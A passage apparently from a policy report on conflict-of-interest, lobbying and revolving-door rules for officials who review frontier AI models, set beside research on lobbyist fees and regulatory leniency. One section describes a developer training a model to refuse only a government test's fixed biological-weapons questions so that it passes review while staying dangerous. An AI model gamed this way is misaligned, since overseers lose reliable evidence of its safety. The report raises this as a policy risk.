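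The exemption matters in practice under Trump. *Trump’s AI-related Investments Pose Possible Conflicts* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a September 2026 Washington Post report that his family's businesses have become "increasingly intertwined" with the AI boom while he has resisted calls to slow the technology. Unlike his recent predecessors, Trump has no blind trust and has continued to trade stocks in office. The Washington Examiner's *Watchdog groups press Trump to reimpose ethics executive order* pointed out that only tradition calls on presidents to avoid such conflicts. Trump's son Eric, who was to run the family company while his father kept ownership, promised a "very large wall" between the company and the government.

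Nobody has shown that these investments affected a decision about a model. Prosecutors would not need to show that for any other official, because taking part in a decision with a known interest in it is itself the offence. Trump must file public reports of his assets and trades, so outsiders can see many of the conflicts even though the law does not forbid them.

### Special government employees

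Section 208 does apply to special government employees, the part-time or temporary officials through whom the government often gets outside expertise. The government appoints them to work no more than 130 days in any 365-day period, with or without pay. The Office of Government Ethics has long treated the limit as a good-faith estimate made at the time of appointment, so a person who unexpectedly works longer does not automatically lose the status. Members of Congress suspected Sacks of exceeding the limit, according to *Warren, Stansbury, Members of Congress Launch Investigation* (2025), from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren.

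The special government employee category exists because few successful scientists or executives would give up their careers to advise the government for a few weeks. These employees can keep their outside jobs, and section 209 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code exempts them from the rule that only the government may pay officials a salary for their government work.

Special government employees can represent private clients more freely than regular officials can. Under 18 U.S.C. § 205, regular officials generally may not act for anyone else before the government in a particular matter, even without pay. For special government employees, the ban covers only matters that involve specific parties, and only if they worked on the matter as officials or it is pending in their own agency.

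A second threshold, of 60 days, loosens the rules further for people who serve only briefly:

- Those who have served no more than 60 days in the past year may represent clients in matters pending in their own agency, provided they did not work on those matters as officials.
- Those who served fewer than 60 days in their last year need not observe the one-year cooling-off period for senior officials.
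- Those who serve no more than 60 days in a year do not have to make their financial disclosures public. They normally file a confidential form instead.

An adviser could therefore spend 50 days a year in the White House, keep a job at an investment firm and disclose its holdings only to ethics lawyers. Unless the White House granted a waiver, Section 208 would still bar the adviser from working on a review of a model in which the firm had a stake, but the public would have little chance of noticing a violation.

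### After leaving office

Former officials can go straight to work for the companies they used to oversee. The Office of Government Ethics' archived summary of section 207, *18 U.S.C. § 207*, notes that none of its seven restrictions prevents anyone from taking a job. The restrictions mainly limit whom former officials may contact on behalf of someone else. Section 207 of the U.S. Code has four main bans on former executive branch officials who want to influence a decision:

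- **Permanent:** They may not contact any federal official about a matter involving specific parties that they worked on personally and substantially.
- **Two years:** They may not contact any federal official about such a matter if it was pending under their official responsibility during their last year.
- **One year, for senior officials:** They may not contact their old department to seek official action on any subject, including broad policy.
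- **Two years, for the most senior officials:** Former cabinet secretaries and top White House aides may not seek official action from their old department, or from high-ranking appointees anywhere in the executive branch.

All four bans cover contacts with the president. Seniority depends mostly on pay, and the threshold for most positions was about $195,000 a year in 2025. A CAISI tester who earned less could leave and immediately call former colleagues on a developer's behalf, as long as the call did not concern a matter covered by either of the first two bans.

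The bigger gap is behind-the-scenes advice. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Permanent restriction on any former employee's representations to United States* applies to communications to federal employees and appearances before them. A former official may write the talking points for a call, explain what worries the testers and predict which arguments will persuade them, as long as nobody presents this to the government as the former official's own view.

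Congress knowingly left this gap when it rewrote these laws in 1962. The House Judiciary Committee struck out words that would have stopped former officials from aiding or assisting others in matters they had worked on, according to a note in the U.S. Code. Congress has since restricted such help in a few cases, including advice to foreign governments and advice that draws on confidential information about trade or treaty negotiations, but it has not done so for reviews of frontier models.

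Section 207 also has an exception for former officials who contact the government solely to provide scientific or technological information, if they follow procedures that the agency accepts. A former tester could use it to warn CAISI about a flaw in a model, but not to argue that the government should ignore the flaw.

### The missing ethics pledge

Presidents have sometimes filled these gaps with a pledge that political appointees must sign. Trump's 2017 pledge banned "lobbying activities" directed at an appointee's former agency for five years, and the National Law Review notes that this term includes background preparation and strategy. He revoked the pledge as he left office in January 2021. Biden's version, the White House's *Executive Order 13989* (2021), barred senior appointees, for a year after they left, from helping with lobbying that they could not do themselves. It covered only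 full-time appointees, so it would not have bound a special government employee.

Trump issued an order revoking Biden's pledge on the day he returned to office in January 2025 and did not replace the pledge, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *On Day One of His Presidency, Trump Ignored Yet Another Ethics Norm*. The Office of Government Ethics's list of legal advisories published by August 2026 includes none about a new pledge. Former officials therefore face only the limits in section 207, as The Hill's *Trump axes Biden-era ethics order, lobbying restrictions* explained at the time.

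Enforcement of those limits depends on the Justice Department, because the Office of Government Ethics can give guidance but cannot prosecute. The office used to publish a yearly survey of conflict-of-interest prosecutions, but it lists no survey for any year after 2023. Trump fired its Senate-confirmed director in 2025, which Warren called a first in her letter. In June 2026 he chose Michael Chamberlain to lead the office. *Trump picks conservative watchdog to head ethics office* (Bogardus, 2026) reports that Chamberlain founded a watchdog group that often raised ethics concerns about Biden's appointees. That experience could make him a vigorous enforcer, but he has yet to show whether he would be as tough on Trump.

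### Lobbying registration

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 is the only one of these laws whose main purpose is to put private persuasion on record. It avoids the biggest weakness of the conflict-of-interest rules because it covers contacts about executive orders and general policy as well as particular matters, but it is limited in whom it covers.

A person is a lobbyist for a client only if the client pays for the work, the person makes more than one lobbying contact, and lobbying takes up at least 20 percent of their work for that client over three months. Time spent on research and preparation for contacts counts towards the 20 percent. A lobbying firm need not register for a client that pays it $3,500 or less in a quarter, and a company with its own lobbyists need not register if it spends $16,000 or less on lobbying in a quarter. Every large AI developer spends well over $16,000.

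Registered lobbyists or their employers report each quarter on the issues they lobbied on, the agencies and houses of Congress they contacted, and roughly how much money was involved. They do not report which officials they spoke to, the dates of those conversations, or what they asked for. A report might therefore show that a company lobbied the White House on "AI executive order" between April and June, but not that its lobbyist called three hours before the order was signed.

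The chief executive's calls would not appear. Running a company takes up most of a chief executive's time, so even one who calls the president every week would probably stay below the 20 percent threshold. The time counts towards the company's lobbying costs, but the company lists only the agencies its lobbyists contacted. Investors who call on their own behalf are also exempt, because nobody is paying them to.

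In November 2026, Stephen Miller, the new White House chief of staff, issued a memo that depends on the same definition. *Stephen Miller Makes It Harder for Lobbyists to Reach Trump Admin* (Chastain, 2026) reports that staff must get approval from the White House Counsel before they meet registered lobbyists. The restriction covers meetings about policy on White House grounds, according to *Stephen Miller fires first shot at ousted Susie Wiles* (Raw Story, 2026). In *Stephen Miller’s White House Decree Immediately Backfires* (Porter, 2026), lobbyists predict that the memo will fail. They have an interest in saying so, but the reported terms support their prediction. Staff could still talk to a lobbyist by telephone or in a nearby café, and could meet an unregistered executive anywhere. The memo may even do harm by making registration a disadvantage for anyone who can avoid it.

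### Advisory committees

Outsiders who advise the government as a group face much stricter rules. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers committees that include outsiders and give the president or an agency collective advice. These committees must have a charter and a balanced membership, announce their meetings, normally hold them in public, and release their minutes and papers. PCAST, the president's science council, is one of them.

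The act does not cover advice from individuals. An official can invite six chief executives to lunch and ask each for an opinion without triggering the act, as long as the official is not seeking a joint recommendation. PCAST's meetings must be open, but its co-chair can call the president privately. Subcommittees that report only to their parent committee can usually meet in private.

The courts have narrowed the act further. After Vice President Dick Cheney led a task force on energy policy in 2001, two advocacy groups sued for its records, alleging that industry lobbyists had taken part so fully that they were members in practice. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2005. It held that outsiders are members only if they have a vote or, where the group works by consensus, a veto. Company executives could therefore attend every meeting of an official task force on frontier models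 and draft its papers without making it subject to the act.

Trump's promised committee to watch over the White House Accord on Super Intelligence may test this. The act should apply if company executives sit on the committee and give advice as a group, but it won't if only officials sit on it and consult the companies one at a time.

### One phone call from five people

Suppose CAISI testers reviewing a developer's new model have found that it can help users break into hospital networks, and White House staff are deciding whether to ask the developer for a delay. Someone calls a senior aide and argues that the testers are exaggerating and that a delay would help China. Any of the five people in the table could make this call in the same words. The former official held a senior job in the Commerce Department and now works for the developer. The adviser, who is a special government employee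 on PCAST, and the donor each own a large block of the developer's shares.

| Caller | Main rule | Is the call legal? | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered lobbyist for the developer | Lobbying Disclosure Act | Yes | The client, the issue, contact with the White House and approximate fees, in a quarterly report |
| The developer's chief executive | None, unless lobbying takes 20 percent of his or her time | Yes | Nothing about the call |
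| Full-time official who left six months ago | Section 207 | No, if the official worked on this review or was responsible for it; otherwise probably yes | Nothing, unless the caller is also a registered lobbyist |
| Serving part-time adviser | Section 208 | No, if the adviser is acting as an official and has no waiver | Any waiver, on request |
| Major donor | Section 201, if the donor offers a trade | Yes, if there is no trade | Donations to candidates, parties and super PACs, but nothing about the call |

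If the review was already under way six months ago and the former official worked on it, the official is permanently banned from contacting the government about it. If it began later, only the one-year ban applies, and that covers the Commerce Department but not the White House. A former White House aide in the same job could not call the White House but might be free to call Commerce, unless the aide had been senior enough for the two-year ban. Either of them could safely write a script for the chief executive to read.

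It is hard to establish in what capacity the adviser is calling. Section 208 applies to work "as a Government officer or employee", and advising a White House aide on a pending review looks like official work. But the adviser could claim to have called privately, as a worried shareholder. The ban on representing others would not settle the question, because the adviser is not speaking for the developer. A prosecutor would have to show from the conversation that the adviser was using the government role, and there may be no record of what was said.

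The aide who takes the call doesn't have to publish anything about it. Any notes would normally be presidential records, which the public can't request until five years after the president leaves office, when the model would be long obsolete.

The answers would be the same if the callers wanted a longer delay, whether they held shares in a rival company or feared the model.

The example only partly supports the claim that existing rules miss these contacts. Section 208 already covers a part-time adviser who takes part in a model review despite a conflict of interest, so the remedy there may be enforcement and fewer waivers. No comparable rule covers the chief executive or the donor. Of the five callers, only the lobbyist must report the contact, and the lobbyist may well have the least influence.

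### The United Kingdom and the European Union

Britain's rules for former officials are broader than those of the United States but weaker. Until October 2025, former ministers and the most senior civil servants had to seek advice on new jobs from the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which could not punish those who ignored it. The government then abolished the committee and split its work between the prime minister's Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards, who handles former ministers, and the Civil Service Commission, which handles senior officials. Former ministers normally may not lobby any part of the government for two years after leaving office. A standard condition also bars them from advising companies on bids for government contracts, which covers some of the behind-the-scenes help that section 207 allows. The rules still do not have the force of law, though ministers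 who seriously break them should now expect to lose their severance pay.

The British lobbying register is narrower than the American one. It covers consultants who contact ministers or the most senior officials for paying clients, but exempts lobbyists who work directly for a company. However, government departments publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organizations, so a chief executive's formal meeting with a minister about a model would normally appear there with a few words on its purpose.

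The European Union comes closest to covering the chief executive. Its transparency register is for organizations and individuals that try to influence EU policy, with no equivalent of the 20 percent threshold. European commissioners, their close advisers and, since January 2025, all managers at the European Commission may hold meetings only with lobbyists and companies on the register, and must publish details of those meetings within two weeks. The rules apply to managers at the AI Office, which supervises the most capable models under the EU's AI Act. They do not cover spontaneous, private or purely social encounters, so a conversation between guests seated together at a state dinner would probably go unrecorded under the EU rules too.

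## Former officials: do clients pay for contacts or for expertise?

Section 207 restricts whom former officials may contact but mostly leaves them free to sell what they know. This approach makes sense if the revolving door is dangerous because of former officials' contacts, but not if the danger comes from their inside knowledge. Economists and political scientists have tried to find out whether clients pay for contacts or knowledge, mainly by studying the fees of people who lobby Congress.

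### What each explanation predicts

On the access view, clients pay a former official for introductions to old colleagues, who give them a hearing that a stranger would not get. The expertise view is that clients pay for an understanding of policy that they lack and that busy legislators want. *From the Halls of Congress to K Street* traces research on both views, including work on expertise from as early as the 1970s.

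Contacts and expertise can also depend on each other. Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, quote John Boehner, a Republican who later became Speaker of the House. He wrote in 2006 that many of the lobbyists who came to legislators' offices were "complete mysteries" to them, and that legislators could tell the honest ones from the dishonest only by knowing them for a long time. If he was right, legislators believe a lobbyist's information partly because they know the lobbyist.

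The two views still lead to different predictions:

| Event | If clients pay for contacts | If clients pay for expertise |
|---|---|---|
| A lobbyist's former boss leaves Congress | The lobbyist's fees fall | Fees hold steady |
| A legislator moves to a new committee | Lobbyists who know the legislator take up the new subject | Lobbyists stay with the old subject |
| The other party takes power | Lobbyists tied to the losing party earn less | Little changes |
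| A subject becomes urgent in Congress | Little changes | Specialists in it earn more |

### What happened to the fees

Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, tested the first prediction on lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, the revenue these lobbyists brought in fell by 24 percent. A lobbyist's knowledge of a subject such as farm policy doesn't change when a senator retires, so a loss of such expertise cannot explain the fall. The fall was immediate and lasting, and it was larger for more senior senators. The Cato Institute, quoting the paper, puts the loss at about $177,000 a year for each lobbyist.

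The three economists checked whether some of these lobbyists were already losing clients or were winding down their careers along with their old bosses. According to an extract in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010), the fall did not continue an earlier trend, and it also appeared in a small group of unexpected departures.

Bertrand and colleagues tested the other predictions with federal lobbying records from 1999 to 2008, which cover about 37,000 lobbyists. They could not see who talked to whom, so they treated a lobbyist's own campaign donation to a politician, typically $500, as a sign that the two knew each other. This is a rough measure, since only 38.6 percent of the 127 lobbyists they found with relatives in Congress had donated to the relative.

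When politicians changed committees, the lobbyists who knew them tended to follow. For example, a lobbyist whose friend moved from a health committee to a defence committee became more likely to take up defence work. The overlap in new subjects was between 17 and 77 percent higher when the lobbyist and politician knew each other. The lower figure comes from stricter comparisons, which account for the habits of each lobbyist and each politician. Lobbyists did not follow politicians of the opposite party.

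In one check, however, Bertrand and colleagues found that lobbyists shared no more subjects with the legislators who had once employed them than with other legislators. They suggest that some of these ties may have lapsed, or that former aides have other connections that matter more to their work.

They also found signs that politicians wanted expertise. Of the lobbyists a typical politician knew, about 26 percent of the specialists belonged to the opposite party, compared with 17 percent of the non-specialists. A politician who wanted to learn from specialists would have reason to cross party lines, because advisers find it harder to exaggerate when the politician also hears from someone with the opposite bias. A politician who only traded favours would have no obvious reason to do so more often for specialists.

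Clients paid for both contacts and expertise, but more for contacts. They paid 3 to 5 percent more when the lobbying team included a specialist in the subject, and 8 to 10 percent more when it included someone connected to a politician who worked on that subject. Bertrand and colleagues put the value of a connected lobbyist at more than $116,000 a year. Lobbyists tied to a party also earned more while that party was in power. When a subject became urgent, specialists in it earned no more than before, because generalists took the extra work.

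The gap may be partly due to the loose definition of a specialist, which covered anyone who did at least a quarter of each year's work on a single subject. The figures are therefore weak evidence of what a developer would pay for someone who has tested frontier models for the government, since very few people have done that and generalists could not easily replace them.

In *Revolving Door Lobbyists and the Value of Congressional Staff Connections*, McCrain (2018) matched lobbying records with the employment histories of congressional staff and found that former staff were worth more as lobbyists mainly because of their ties to former co-workers. The gain could reach hundreds of thousands of dollars, depending on whom they knew, according to McCrain's *Cashing In On Connections*. This result may also apply to AI model reviews, where staff run the tests and write the advice.

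*Political connections shape the business models of lobbying firms*, a later study by Egerod and McCrain, examines the reverse move, from lobbying firms into government. When a firm's lobbyist took a government job, the firm lost that person's expertise but gained a contact. Using records from 2001 to 2020, the study found that such a firm's revenue then rose by 36 percent, or about $320,000 a year. That increase is hard to explain if clients were paying mainly for expertise. The firms sold the new connection to existing clients as a premium service.

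Egerod and McCrain also found that connections to congressional offices were worth more than connections to executive agencies. Contacts may therefore be worth less in lobbying over frontier models, since the agency that tests them is part of the executive branch. The White House may be an exception. In the data that Bertrand and colleagues used, White House experience raised fees more than any other kind, and a team made up entirely of former White House staff cost about 20 percent more. Clients would be right to pay this premium if a president can set aside what the agencies have agreed, as in May 2026.

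### What the fees leave open

All of these studies measure what clients pay, and a client can pay for a contact that changes nothing. Executives may overrate their lobbyists, who have an incentive to encourage this. They may want early warning of a decision they have no hope of changing. Or they may hire a former official because their rivals have, and the two sides' efforts could cancel out even if the fees are high. To show an effect on policy, a researcher would have to compare decisions, for instance by checking whether a client's favoured amendments became less likely to pass after the senator its lobbyist was connected to had left.

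A senator's departure doesn't cleanly separate the value of contacts from the value of knowledge either. When a senator leaves, the lobbyist loses a contact, and what he or she knew about that senator's worries, voters and habits loses its value too. Bertrand and colleagues accept that connected lobbyists may earn more because they know a politician's constituency well, or because the politician trusts them.

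The studies therefore give much better support to the claim that interested people get access than to the claim that access changes decisions.

### Former Biden officials at AI companies

AI companies have hired many people who worked for President Biden. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, wants the next Democratic president to keep such people out of senior posts. Its tracker, *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), listed 98 former senior officials at the start of August. According to the group's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026), OpenAI had hired 22 of them, Anthropic 14 and Meta nine.

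Several former officials now deal with the parts of government they came from. Katrina Mulligan, a former Pentagon official, runs OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government. Joel Meyer worked on the first AI task force at the Department of Homeland Security and now leads Anthropic's work for civilian agencies. The Daily Beast reported that Anthropic had also hired Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council, and Elizabeth Kelly, a former White House economic adviser. Kelly was also the first director of what is now CAISI.

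These figures have no comparison group, so they cannot show whether AI companies hired more of Biden's officials than banks or law firms did. The tracker also leaves out people who served other presidents. It counts venture capital firms, consultancies and trade groups as part of the AI industry, and some of the jobs have little to do with lobbying, such as managing Meta's child safety project. The newsletter with the company totals includes no comment from the people it names. The Revolving Door Project concedes that some officials may have meant to stay in government before the Trump administration pushed them out.

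Staff lists also go out of date quickly. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, became Anthropic's chief of global affairs in August, according to the San Francisco Daily Journal's *Former Justice Cuéllar joins Anthropic as global affairs chief* (2026). Within days, The Information (2026) reported a change in the company's policy leadership.

Access alone does not easily explain the timing of the hires. Most of a Biden appointee's political contacts left government when Biden did, and the connection could do harm with the new administration. Varnham O'Regan reports in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* that Anthropic's early hires annoyed Trump officials who worked on AI. After months of searching, the company was close to hiring a Republican as its head of government relations. In March 2026 David Sacks, then Trump's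 AI adviser, attacked Anthropic online over its Biden-era staff, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative site.

If Anthropic wanted contacts with the people in power, these former officials were a poor choice. It may have wanted their expertise, or their ties to career officials who had stayed on. The Revolving Door Project says companies are preparing for the next Democratic administration, in which the same people could hold high office. In that case, Anthropic would be paying for access that would come years later, if at all.

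OpenAI's recent hires for state policy fit the access view better. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reports that Jessica Schumer, a former Obama official, will cover the Northeast and Caulder Harvill-Childs, a Republican, the Southeast. The company appears to have matched each person's party to the region's politics. But both had run public policy for large technology companies, so OpenAI was also hiring experience. Schumer is the daughter of Chuck Schumer, the Senate minority leader, though her new job deals with the states, not Congress. OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, was chief of staff to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, until December 2020, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

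### Sunak, Osborne and Cédric O

Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, became a paid part-time adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025. He had left office in July 2024, so he still needed advice from the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA). The committee saw no sign that he had made any decision in office in the hope of getting either job. But it thought people could reasonably fear that he would give the companies unfair access to government, at a time of heavy lobbying over AI rules.

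ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on the Anthropic job set these conditions, and its letter on Microsoft set essentially the same ones:

- Sunak must never use privileged information from his time in office.
- For two years after leaving office, he must not lobby the British government for the company, use his contacts to help it, or be the first to get in touch.
- For the same two years, he must not advise on bids or contracts with the government.
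- His other advice during that time must be limited to strategy, economics and geopolitics, and must not conflict with his work as prime minister.

According to ACOBA, Sunak met Anthropic at one roundtable as prime minister, whereas he announced a £2.5 billion investment by Microsoft, which sells the government about £1.4 billion of services a year.

His own account fits the expertise view. He told the committee that Anthropic had approached him, and that his background in finance and technology, more than his time in office, made him a natural fit. He said he would work as a kind of "internal think tank", have no contact with the government and give his pay to a charity he and his wife had founded. Anthropic confirmed in writing that other staff would handle any dealings with the government. This is weak evidence about what the companies wanted, because the conditions stopped him from selling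 anything but expertise. The two-year limits ran out in July 2026, leaving only the ban on using privileged information and a separate parliamentary rule against paid lobbying by MPs.

George Osborne, a former chancellor of the exchequer, was free of such limits long before OpenAI hired him. Reuters' *OpenAI taps former UK finance minister Osborne to lead global Stargate expansion* (2025) reports that he left the Treasury in 2016 and was due to start at OpenAI in January 2026. He runs OpenAI for Countries, which helps governments build AI infrastructure, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Ex-UK Treasury Chief Osborne for Global AI Push* (2025). Contact with officials is a large part of the job, and RTÉ reported in January 2026 that he was pitching the scheme to governments. UKTN (2025) quotes Osborne as saying he joined because OpenAI's leaders "care very deeply about their mission" to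 develop AI responsibly.

Osborne's knowledge of the Treasury is a decade old and would be little help with AI policy now. OpenAI is more likely to value his fame and other ministers' willingness to meet him. A cooling-off period of ordinary length would not remove that advantage. He is also selling infrastructure openly on the company's behalf, which is very different from privately asking for a model's release.

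Cédric O's case is closer to AI rulemaking. O was France's minister for digital affairs until May 2022. In April 2023 he became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral, the French AI developer, and he advised it on public affairs until February 2024. The chair of a parliamentary inquiry gave these dates at a May 2026 hearing (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 45*, 2026). While a co-founder of Mistral, O sat on France's national committee of AI experts, according to the PRAIRIE Institute.

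PYMNTS reported that Catherine Morin-Desailly, a French senator, had accused O and Mistral of trying to weaken the EU's AI Act. A member of the Assemblée nationale later asked whether France's ethics authority, the HATVP, had been too lenient with a former digital minister who lobbied European institutions for a well-known French AI company. He did not name the minister, but the description fits O. At the 2026 hearing, O argued under oath that regulation will always arrive too late, and that Europe can defend its values only if it has companies able to compete with American ones. O helped to found such a company, though he may well believe the argument.

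French law makes it a crime for former ministers to work for or invest in a company they supervised in the previous three years. When O planned an education company in 2024, HATVP's *Délibération n° 2024-222 du 27 septembre 2024* (2024) reasoned that he could not have supervised a company that did not yet exist. The same reasoning would presumably apply to Mistral, which he helped found 11 months after leaving office. A minister who starts an AI company therefore runs less legal risk than one who joins an established developer.

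The authority still imposed conditions on O in the case of the education company. He could not approach serving ministers who had been in government with him, or members of his own ministerial staff who still held public posts, for three years after they stopped working together. He also could not approach his former departments until May 2025. Such conditions are normal in France. The authority attached them to 76.7 percent of its opinions and refused permission in only 3 percent, according to HATVP (2026).

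### An adviser who never contacts the government

Suppose a tester leaves CAISSI for a developer and never speaks to an official again. Before the developer submits a new model, the former tester explains which results alarm the reviewers, whose opinions matter in the office, and how much evidence the reviewers want before they trust a safeguard.

Section 207 generally allows a former government tester to advise a developer, and the tester does not have to register as a lobbyist. The advice is not informal influence by itself, but if the developer's chief executive then calls an official privately to get the model cleared, the advice makes that call more likely to work.

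The case fits neither explanation well, because the former tester is selling knowledge about particular people, and much of it would become worthless if those people left CAISSI. Researchers who tracked the tester's pay would see it fall when the chief reviewer resigned, and might conclude that the tester sells contacts. Some of the 24 percent that former Senate staff lost may have been payment for this kind of advice. If so, a rule against contacting old colleagues would still let former officials sell part of what clients are buying.

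Whether the advice harms the public depends on what the tester reveals. If the developer learns that reviewers distrust safeguards that fail in long conversations, and repairs those safeguards, the model is safer and the review goes faster. But suppose the tester tells the developer that CAISI checks for help with biological weapons by asking the same 200 questions each time. The developer could train the model to refuse only those questions. The model would pass the review but remain dangerous, because it would still answer similar questions.

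Advice on persuasion falls between contacts and expertise. A former tester might tell a client that the chief reviewer is impressed by outside experts and bored by statistics. This reveals no secret and doesn't make the model safer, but it may help a weak case succeed. A campaign group that wanted the release delayed could hire a former tester for the same kind of advice.

The conditions on Sunak went further than the American rules, because they limited what he could tell the company in private as well as whom he could contact. But they relied on his word and the company's, since outsiders cannot hear what an adviser says in internal meetings. If a similar limit barred a former tester from discussing the government's reviews at all, the tester would find it hard to teach a developer how to test its models properly, which may be the most useful thing he or she has to offer. CAISSI could avoid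 part of this problem by writing new test questions whenever a tester leaves for a developer. The old questions would then be much less useful to the developer, and the tester could still explain what makes a good test.

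## Officials who may later work for the industry

Hoping to work for a developer may affect a government tester, even if nobody at the company has ever mentioned a job. The hope is not informal influence by itself, but it gives the tester an extra reason to agree if someone from the company calls about a model under review.

### Two opposite incentives

An official who wants a job at a company might go easy on it, even without a deal. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) points out that a bribe needs an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower can expose, but an official can work out what an industry rewards by watching whom it hires. A prosecutor then has no agreement to find. Section 208 does not apply until the official is negotiating for a job, which may be years after the leniency.

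The hope of a later industry job could also make an official tougher. If companies hire former officials for their expertise, an ambitious official has reason to learn the rules thoroughly and win difficult cases that future employers will notice. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, describe a less flattering version called "regulatory schooling", in which officials may favour complicated rules because companies will later pay more for knowledge of them. This would make the rules needlessly complex without weakening enforcement.

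### Evidence of leniency

The best evidence that officials favour future employers comes from the US patent office. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked about a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and the law firms that filed them. Many examiners later join such firms, and those who did had granted their future employers 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points. The lower figures come from the strictest comparison, which accounts for each examiner's general generosity and each firm's success with other examiners.

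An examiner might simply prefer a firm that files good applications, and apply for a job there for that reason. Several results count against this explanation:

- Examiners were also more generous to firms in the same ZIP code as their future employer, which might have hired them but did not.
- The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners.
- Examiners who later left were more generous to firms near their old university, where they were more likely to end up working. Examiners who stayed at the patent office were not.

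The extra patents also seem to have been of lower quality, since later patents cited them 21 to 27 percent less often. The office assigns applications more or less at random within each technical speciality, so examiners could not have produced these results by picking easy applications.

Analysts at credit-rating agencies work for private companies, but their job resembles a regulator's because investors rely on their judgement of risk. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) studied analysts who left to work for firms they had rated, and compared their ratings with those from other agencies. The departing analysts had inflated the ratings of their future employers but not those of other firms. The effect was modest, about a tenth of a standard deviation according to Tabakovic and Wollmann. *The Revolving Door of Sell-Side Analysts* (2019) found a similar pattern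 among analysts who recommend shares. In their last year before moving to a company they covered, these analysts were more optimistic about it than other analysts were.

### Evidence of rigour

Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, found both incentives within one agency, Moody's. Kempf followed 245 analysts who rated bundles of loans and other debts there between 2000 and 2009, and judged each analyst's accuracy by how much a separate Moody's team later had to correct the ratings. About 27 percent of the analysts moved to a prestigious investment bank that sold such bundles. Analysts one standard deviation more accurate than their peers were 78 percent more likely to make this move.

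Accurate analysts might have been more able to begin with, so to separate ability from effort, Kempf looked at how the same analyst's work changed as bank jobs became easier or harder to get. A one standard deviation rise in the chance of a bank job improved accuracy by roughly 40 percent. But analysts who were optimistic about a particular bank's deals were also more likely to get a job at that bank. Rating every bank's deals generously did not improve their chances.

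Lawyers who left the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for law firms that often defend clients against it had been tougher than their colleagues. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) traced 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounts. Some 31 percent left for private law firms. Those who joined these defence firms had won larger damages, and their cases were more likely to lead to criminal proceedings or name the chief executive as a defendant. Lawyers who joined a firm at the 75th percentile for SEC work had won 28 percent more in damages than those who joined a typical firm.

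However, some outcomes were weaker when these lawyers worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or later joined firms with many former SEC staff. The study also covers only cases the SEC chose to bring. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, objected in *Dangerous Liaisons* (2013) that such research misses investigations the SEC drops without charges, where a favour would be hardest to see. deHaan and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

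Later evidence makes the objection more serious. *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) used pay records for 22 million federal employees. Staff who leave with pay above a threshold are banned from contacting their old agency for one year. In 33 agencies, suspiciously many staff earned just under that threshold, and they gave up an average of $6,400 to stay below it. SEC staff were exempt until 2013, and the clustering at the SEC began in 2014. Once the ban applied, SEC lawyers above the threshold had worse outside prospects and increased their enforcement activity, which suggests that the prospect of a private job had been holding them back. Both findings about the SEC could be true if ambitious lawyers brought fewer cases but fought hard in the ones they brought.

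Bank regulation gives the weakest evidence of the four settings. Lucca and colleagues collected about 35,000 online CVs of people who had worked for US bank regulators. They found that more regulators moved to the private sector when enforcement was strict, whereas we would expect fewer to move if banks rewarded leniency. But banks may have needed people who understood the regulators' demands, and the data cannot show whether those who left had been strict themselves. Lucca and colleagues call their test "admittedly naïve to some extent".

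### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less than they seem to, because they measure different things.

| Officials or analysts | Likely employer | Work in general | Treatment of the future employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent examiners | Law firms that file applications | About 7 percent more grants than colleagues | A further 13 to 18 percent more grants |
| Credit analysts who join firms they rated | The rated firms | No sign of inflated ratings for others | Inflated ratings |
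| Moody's analysts of bundled debt | Investment banks | More accurate than colleagues | Optimism raises the chance of a job |
| SEC lawyers | Law firms that defend clients | Tougher, if they join specialist firms | Not measured directly |
| Bank regulators | Banks | More departures when enforcement is strict | Not measured |

Most of the evidence that these officials are rigorous concerns their work in general, while the evidence of leniency mostly concerns their treatment of one employer. An official could therefore do excellent work overall but still be lenient towards a favoured company, and a study that averaged all their decisions might miss this.

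It also matters who can see an official's work. An SEC lawyer's case goes through a court, where the opposing law firm can judge the lawyer's skill. At the patent office, conditions make it easier for an examiner to do a law firm a favour. The examiner's name appears on the letters sent to the firm, so the firm knows who handled the application. The examiner's supervisor, who also has cases and a target to meet, often approves the decision with little checking. Examiners can also discuss an application with the firm by telephone or in person, and the office does not require them to record the conversation.

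Discretion works in a similar way. A patent examiner can nearly always find wording narrow enough to grant, so a generous decision seldom looks like an error. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found the bunching below the pay threshold mainly in agencies with more freedom to use their powers, such as those that can sue on their own.

Employers also want different things from the people they might hire. A firm that defends clients against the SEC values lawyers who can build a strong case, so an SEC lawyer can improve their job prospects by being tough. But a company that wants a high credit rating gains nothing from an analyst who gives it a low one. A research review summarized in *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) likewise concludes that the revolving door's merits vary from agency to agency.

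### Which pattern fits model testing

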